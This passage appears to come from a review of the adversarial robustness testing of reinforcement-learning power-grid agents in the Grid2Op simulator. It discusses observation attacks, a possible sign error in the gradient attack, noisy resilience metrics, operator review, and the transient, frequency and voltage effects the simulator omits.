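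As with line attacks, random disturbances greatly understated what a trained attacker could do. But the two deliberate attacks can't be compared fairly, because the learned attacker could replace a reading with zero or a very large number, while the gradient program had to keep its changes within 10%. A simple plausibility check might catch a reading that suddenly jumps to a thousand times a line's normal flow. The results do not show how much damage the learned attacker could do with small changes alone.

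The gradient program may also contain a mistake. The published algorithm adds the sign of the gradient where it should subtract it, so for positive readings it makes the agent's chosen action more attractive. If the code does the same, this could help explain why so few decisions changed and why the agent's reward per action rose to more than 120% of normal.

Some of the resilience measures are too noisy to be very useful. The total loss of reward per 1,000 steps was 47 when random errors had a probability of 20%, then 146 at 40%, 55 at 60%, 111 at 80% and 78 at 100%. A reliable measure of damage should rise as errors become more frequent. Tjhay and colleagues also do not specify what values an agent would have to reach before an operator could consider it safe.

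These agents are meant to recommend actions to a human operator, who reviews them and can reject them. The experiment carried out every action directly, so it shows what could happen without that review. An operator looking at the same false readings might also miss the problem. Simulating an action first, as the leading competition agents did, would offer little protection on a real grid, because the simulation would start from the false readings. Nobody has yet combined the two kinds of attack in these tests, for example by disconnecting a line while the agent's data still shows it in service.

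### What the simulator leaves out between steps

A real operator has to watch the flow on each line, the voltage, and the balance between production and consumption. The simulator handled the last two for the agents, using a model that leaves out much of what happens in the seconds after a fault.

Grid2Op's *Introduction* describes the software as a tool for simulating steady-state power flow over time. A steady state is the condition in which a grid settles once everything has stopped changing. The simulator goes through the following sequence at each five-minute step, as Grid2Op's developers explain:

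1. It reads the new production and consumption, and applies the agent's action and any attack.
2. It solves the equations for voltages and flows. If the solver finds no solution, the run ends.
3. It disconnects any line that has been overloaded for too long or by too much.
4. If it has disconnected a line, it solves the equations again and repeats the check.

An entire cascade can therefore happen within one step. The simulator computes which lines trip, but not the seconds or minutes between trips.

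A line-attack test also leaves out the fault itself. When lightning strikes a real line, the voltage nearby drops sharply until protection equipment disconnects the line, usually within a fraction of a second. Meanwhile, generators near the fault can speed up and fall out of step with the rest of the grid. Kelly and colleagues note that the challenge does not consider protection on the scale of milliseconds. In the simulation, the line is in service at one step and out at the next, and the grid moves directly to its new steady state if one exists, whereas a real grid may never reach that state.

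Line-attack tests also leave out frequency collapse. European grids run at 50 hertz, and the frequency falls when consumption exceeds production. A deviation of about 2 hertz will probably bring down the whole grid, according to Kelly and colleagues. This cannot happen in the simulator, because it keeps production and consumption equal at every step. The omission matters less when the grid loses a line than when it loses a large power plant, but losing a line can also cut off a plant or split the grid.

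A line-attack test can also miss voltage failures, even though the solver computes voltage. Operators normally keep voltage between 90% and 110% of its intended value. If it falls too far, it can collapse and black out the grid, as has happened in several major disturbances. The organisers didn't let agents control voltage because that would have made the problem much more complex. Grid2Op can model automatic voltage correction, but its developers list protection against voltage violations as a future addition. An agent could therefore leave part of the grid at a dangerously low voltage without penalty, as long as no line overloaded and the solver found a solution.

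The run ends when the solver fails, whether the cause is a real voltage collapse or only a numerical difficulty. The simulation does not show how a collapse would develop or whether an operator could stop it.

The developers chose this level of detail because they wanted to study decisions that people make today, roughly minute by minute, and most faster control is automatic. This is reasonable for comparing ways to relieve overloaded lines, but the agent's decisions also affect what the automatic systems have to handle. Splitting a substation may clear an overload but also weaken the connection between two groups of generators, so that the next fault pushes them out of step, and the competition would count only the cleared overload.

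Competitions could use more detailed physics without a new framework, because Grid2Op can in theory work with any solver, including one that simulates the grid from moment to moment and reports to the agent every five minutes. The developers mention this option in their documentation, but the section that should explain it is still a short to-do note.
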